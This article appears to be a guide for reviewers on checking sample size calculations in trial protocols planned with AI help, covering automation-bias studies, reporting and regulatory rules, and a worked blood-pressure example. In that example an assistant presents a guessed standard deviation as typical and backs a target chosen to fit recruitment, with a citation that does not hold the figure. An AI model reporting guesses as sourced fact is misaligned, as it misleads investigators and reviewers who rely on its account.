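Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their correct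 answer in 23 of 25 of these cases, while those who thought a source supported the system kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and the persuasive citations weren't assigned at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The result is still a reason to be wary of checking references by skimming them. The physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the system's. Writing down a plausible standard deviation before reading the protocol probably helps a reviewer, but doesn't fully protect them.

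Some professionals trust AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies, ten of which described over-reliance or related biases, while others found clinicians dismissing alerts or distrusting the AI. A committee that rejected every number an AI assistant helped produce would lose some good calculations.

### Whether stated uncertainty helps

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers are more careful when an assistant labels its guesses. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

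None of the three formats improved accuracy, which was 66% without uncertainty information and 62% to 65% with it. People who saw a score for each reasoning step clicked a source link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web less often. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The participants weren't professionals. The scores came from a small model that was often overconfident, so better-calibrated warnings might be more useful. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which showing a model's confidence made people's trust more realistic but did not by itself improve their decisions.

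The most encouraging result is for a warning that came partly from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Language models also make many of the same mistakes, and they may be worse at detecting those than planted errors.

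Explanations of AI output have a similarly mixed record. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard output were not measurably more accurate than those without it, but an explanation of the model's reasoning helped physicians correct its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

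A label such as "assumed" in a protocol helps the reviewer find the values that need checking. The reviewer still has to check them, and may be less inclined to if the paragraph already seems candid.

### What the reporting rules already require

Existing reporting guidelines already give reviewers grounds to ask where a sample size came from. Under SPIRIT 2025, a protocol should explain how the investigators determined the sample size, including "all assumptions supporting the sample size calculation". A reviewer can therefore send back a protocol that gives 122 patients per arm but no standard deviation. CONSORT 2025 has the same item for the final report, and a separate one for interim analyses and stopping guidelines.

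ICH E9 says the protocol should give the method used to calculate the sample size, the estimate of every quantity in the calculation, and the basis for each estimate. Investigators should also examine how the sample size changes if the assumptions are wrong, and the guideline suggests reporting a range of sizes. In a confirmatory trial, the assumptions should normally come from published data or earlier trials, so a value that an AI assistant recalled from memory would not normally qualify.

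SPIRIT and CONSORT have no item on AI help with planning. Their extensions, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, apply to trials that test an AI tool, not to trials planned with one. But the guidance on SPIRIT and CONSORT already covers where the values in a sample size calculation came from, so if the standard deviation came from a chatbot, an honest account has to name the chatbot.

These documents have limited force. SPIRIT and CONSORT are reporting guidelines that matter mainly because journals and funders ask for them, and ICH E9 applies to drug trials intended for regulators. They also cover what investigators disclose, so a protocol can satisfy every item and still be based on a poor estimate.

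### Rules on the use of AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft with non-binding recommendations. The FDA drug centre's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft in June 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had raised doubts about the agency's plans. A search for a final version could also include "super intelligence", the term the FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.

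It is unclear whether the draft covers sample size planning. The draft applies to AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but it excludes uses such as drafting a submission, as long as they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or "the reliability of results from a nonclinical or clinical study".

An assistant that only tidies the wording of a sample size paragraph is therefore outside the scope. It is less clear whether the scope covers an assistant that supplies the standard deviation. Its guess can determine whether a trial has 90% or 74% power, which arguably affects how reliable the results are. However, the draft's background section does not list sample size planning among the uses of AI, and a sample size is not itself evidence that a drug works. The question largely goes away once a person replaces the assistant's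 guess with a sourced value, because the protocol no longer depends on the model. Sponsors who are still unsure can ask the FDA, which encourages them to do so early.

The draft's method is useful even if the guidance doesn't apply. It defines the question and the model's role, then assesses risk from how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The risk is low when an assistant finds an earlier trial and a statistician then reads it, but high when the assistant's memory is the only source for the standard deviation used to plan a large trial.

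The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not seem to have a specific rule on AI-assisted sample sizes either. Its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines makes the company applying for approval responsible for ensuring that its models and data are fit for purpose. The paper also calls for close human supervision when AI is used for product information, because language models produce plausible text that may be wrong. In January 2026, the EMA and FDA published ten joint principles for good AI practice in drug development, which the FDA says companies can consider.

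Most leading medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which tells authors to disclose AI assistance and explain how they used it. A chatbot cannot be listed as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Funders' rules vary. In 2023, a group of UK research funders asked applicants to acknowledge AI-generated content in their proposals, and the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications, partly to protect confidentiality. A reviewer should check the rules before pasting a protocol into a chatbot.

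The assistant and its developer do not become responsible for the sample size. ICH E9 assumes that a qualified and experienced statistician is responsible for a trial's statistical work, and the sponsor and lead investigator remain responsible for the whole protocol. A committee is responsible for its decision to approve the trial, but not for the assumed standard deviation. It can reasonably ask for the name of the person who will defend each assumed value.

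### The check, in order

1. **Recompute the sample size from the stated inputs.** Use the formula or an established program, not the assistant that produced the number or a second chatbot that may share its errors. A difference of one or two patients usually reflects a different method. A factor of two often means that someone confused the total with the number per arm, and a factor of four may mean a missing term. If an input is absent and the calculation can't be repeated, return the protocol.

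2. **Trace each input to its source and open it.** Find the figure on the page. Confirm that it describes similar patients, the same outcome and the same time point, and that it is a standard deviation and not a standard error. If an assistant pooled several trials, ask which ones and by what method. When Dobler and colleagues gave o4-mini the same data and the same instructions ten times, it produced ten different sets of pooled results. Most of the analyses looked technically sound, so the result alone would not have revealed the choices behind it.

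3. **Ask whether the target difference is important, realistic or merely convenient.** Somebody should be able to say which patients or clinicians consider it worthwhile, and what evidence suggests that the treatment can achieve it. Then work backwards from the number of patients the clinics expect to recruit. If the detectable difference matches the target almost exactly, ask which came first.

4. **Vary each nuisance parameter.** Raise the standard deviation by a quarter, double the dropout rate and, if the target is a relative reduction, lower the baseline rate by a third. Changes of this size are reasonable because human planners have often been at least that far off. If power collapses, the investigators need a better source or a design that allows for the uncertainty.

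5. **Look for signs of a filled gap.** Common ones are a difference of exactly half a standard deviation, an outcome without a time point, and a citation that doesn't contain the figure. Even a named source may need a follow-up question. Villavicencio and colleagues planned their own study around "medium" effects of f = 0.20 and an odds ratio of 2.0, "based on pilot data", and a reviewer would want to see the pilot's results.

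6. **Ask for the conversation record.** It should be complete and include the date and the model's name, with any patient details removed. Running the prompt again is no substitute, because the answer may differ and, as Dobler and colleagues point out, OpenAI may update a model without telling users. Find the first appearance of each value and note whether the investigator or the assistant supplied it. Look too for requests to justify a number that someone had already chosen.

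A committee member with no statistical training can do much of this checking, such as opening a reference or asking who chose the 5 mmHg figure. If no record of the AI chat exists, the investigators can state in writing which values came from an assistant. Few people save their chats, so a missing record is not evidence of misconduct.

### A paragraph that reads well

Suppose a reviewer receives this invented paragraph from the blood-pressure trial:

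> The primary outcome is systolic blood pressure. A difference of 5 mmHg is widely regarded as clinically meaningful, and the standard deviation was 12 mmHg in an earlier trial in similar patients (reference 14). The trial needs 122 patients per arm for 90% power at a two-sided significance level of 5%. Allowing for 10% dropout, we will recruit 136 patients per arm, or 272 in total.

The calculation is correct, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would approve it. Independent software gives 122 or 123 per arm, depending on the method, and 122 divided by 0.9 is 136, rounded up.

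The reviewer opens reference 14 and finds that it doesn't support the protocol's standard deviation of 12 mmHg. It is a real trial of a related drug in 240 patients, but it reports a standard deviation only for readings at entry, which is 9 mmHg. The number 12 appears only as the length of the trial in weeks. The paper does support the dropout rate, since 24 of its 240 patients had no final reading, but the protocol doesn't cite it for that.

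The protocol gives no source for the target difference. It uses the phrase "widely regarded" without identifying who holds that view, and it does not mention what patients think or what similar drugs have achieved. Elsewhere, it gives the clinics' recruitment estimate as 275 patients. With 10% dropout and a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, that number is just enough to detect a difference of 5.0 mmHg with 90% power. This could be a coincidence, but the reviewer should ask whether the target difference was chosen to fit the recruitment estimate.

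Power falls to 74% if the standard deviation is 15 mmHg, to 87% if 20% of patients drop out instead of 10%, and to 69% if both happen. The ratio of 5 to 12 isn't a round standardised effect, which would have been a warning sign. But the paragraph leaves out when the clinics will measure blood pressure, and without that time point nobody can judge whether any standard deviation is the right one.

According to the conversation record, nobody lied, but the size of the trial came from the recruitment estimate of 275 patients and a guess at the standard deviation. The investigator first asked what difference 275 patients could detect. The assistant assumed a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, called it typical, and answered "about 5 mmHg". The investigator then asked for a paragraph justifying 5 mmHg, and later for a reference.

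The reviewer returns the protocol with two questions, one about each value. The investigators interview patients and clinicians, look up trials of related drugs, and analyse a small pilot that they had not thought to use. They then rewrite the paragraph:

> The primary outcome is systolic blood pressure at week 12, which we will compare between arms at the two-sided 5% significance level. The target difference is 5 mmHg, the smallest benefit that most of the 15 patients and 5 clinicians we interviewed considered worth a daily tablet (appendix 2). In two trials of related drugs, the differences were 4 and 6 mmHg (references 15 and 16). In our pilot, with 20 patients per arm, the standard deviation at week 12 was 12 mmHg. A pilot this small can easily underestimate it, so we planned for the 80% upper confidence limit, 13.4 mmHg. By the standard formula for two means, 90% power requires 151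 patients per arm. In an earlier 12-week trial, 24 of 240 patients had no final reading (reference 14). We therefore allow for 10% dropout by recruiting 168 patients per arm, or 336 in total. Power would be 83% if the standard deviation were 15 mmHg, and 74% if the true difference were 4 mmHg. An AI assistant found references 14 to 16 and helped draft this paragraph. The trial statistician read each source and repeated the calculation independently.

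The interviews supported the assistant's guess of 5 mmHg, and the pilot's standard deviation matched its guess of 12. The trial still grew by 64 patients, because the investigators now know how uncertain the standard deviation is and have allowed for it.

It also needs 61 more patients than the clinics expected to recruit. The investigators can add a clinic or recruit for longer. If neither is possible, they can keep the 5 mmHg target and report that 275 patients would give about 83% power. A funder may well accept that, and would at least know the trial's power before deciding.

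### What the check cannot catch

A value from a good source can still be wrong for the new trial. Only data from that trial can show this, which is a reason to plan a blinded check of the standard deviation even after a careful review.

Opening every citation also doesn't reveal relevant uncited studies. If the assistant found the two trials of related drugs with effects of 4 and 6 mmHg but missed three with effects of 1 or 2 mmHg, the rewritten paragraph would still pass every step. A reviewer who knows the field may notice the gap. Other reviewers can run a short search, or ask the investigators how they searched and which trials they left out.

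The conversation record may be incomplete, because an investigator can delete messages, submit only the last of several chats, or deny having used an assistant. Software that claims to detect AI-written text would not help much, since knowing whether a person or an assistant wrote a paragraph doesn't show whether the standard deviation in it is sound or invented. Asking for the source of each number works in either case and doesn't require anyone to prove who wrote what.

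The check also doesn't test whether the main outcome and the comparison were well chosen. If an assistant steered the investigators towards measuring blood pressure instead of strokes because the trial would need fewer patients, the sample size may be correct for a trial that answers a less useful question. Reviewers have to judge those choices from the whole protocol.

Reviewers also see only the trials submitted to them, so they cannot question an overcautious guess that led investigators to give up before writing a protocol.
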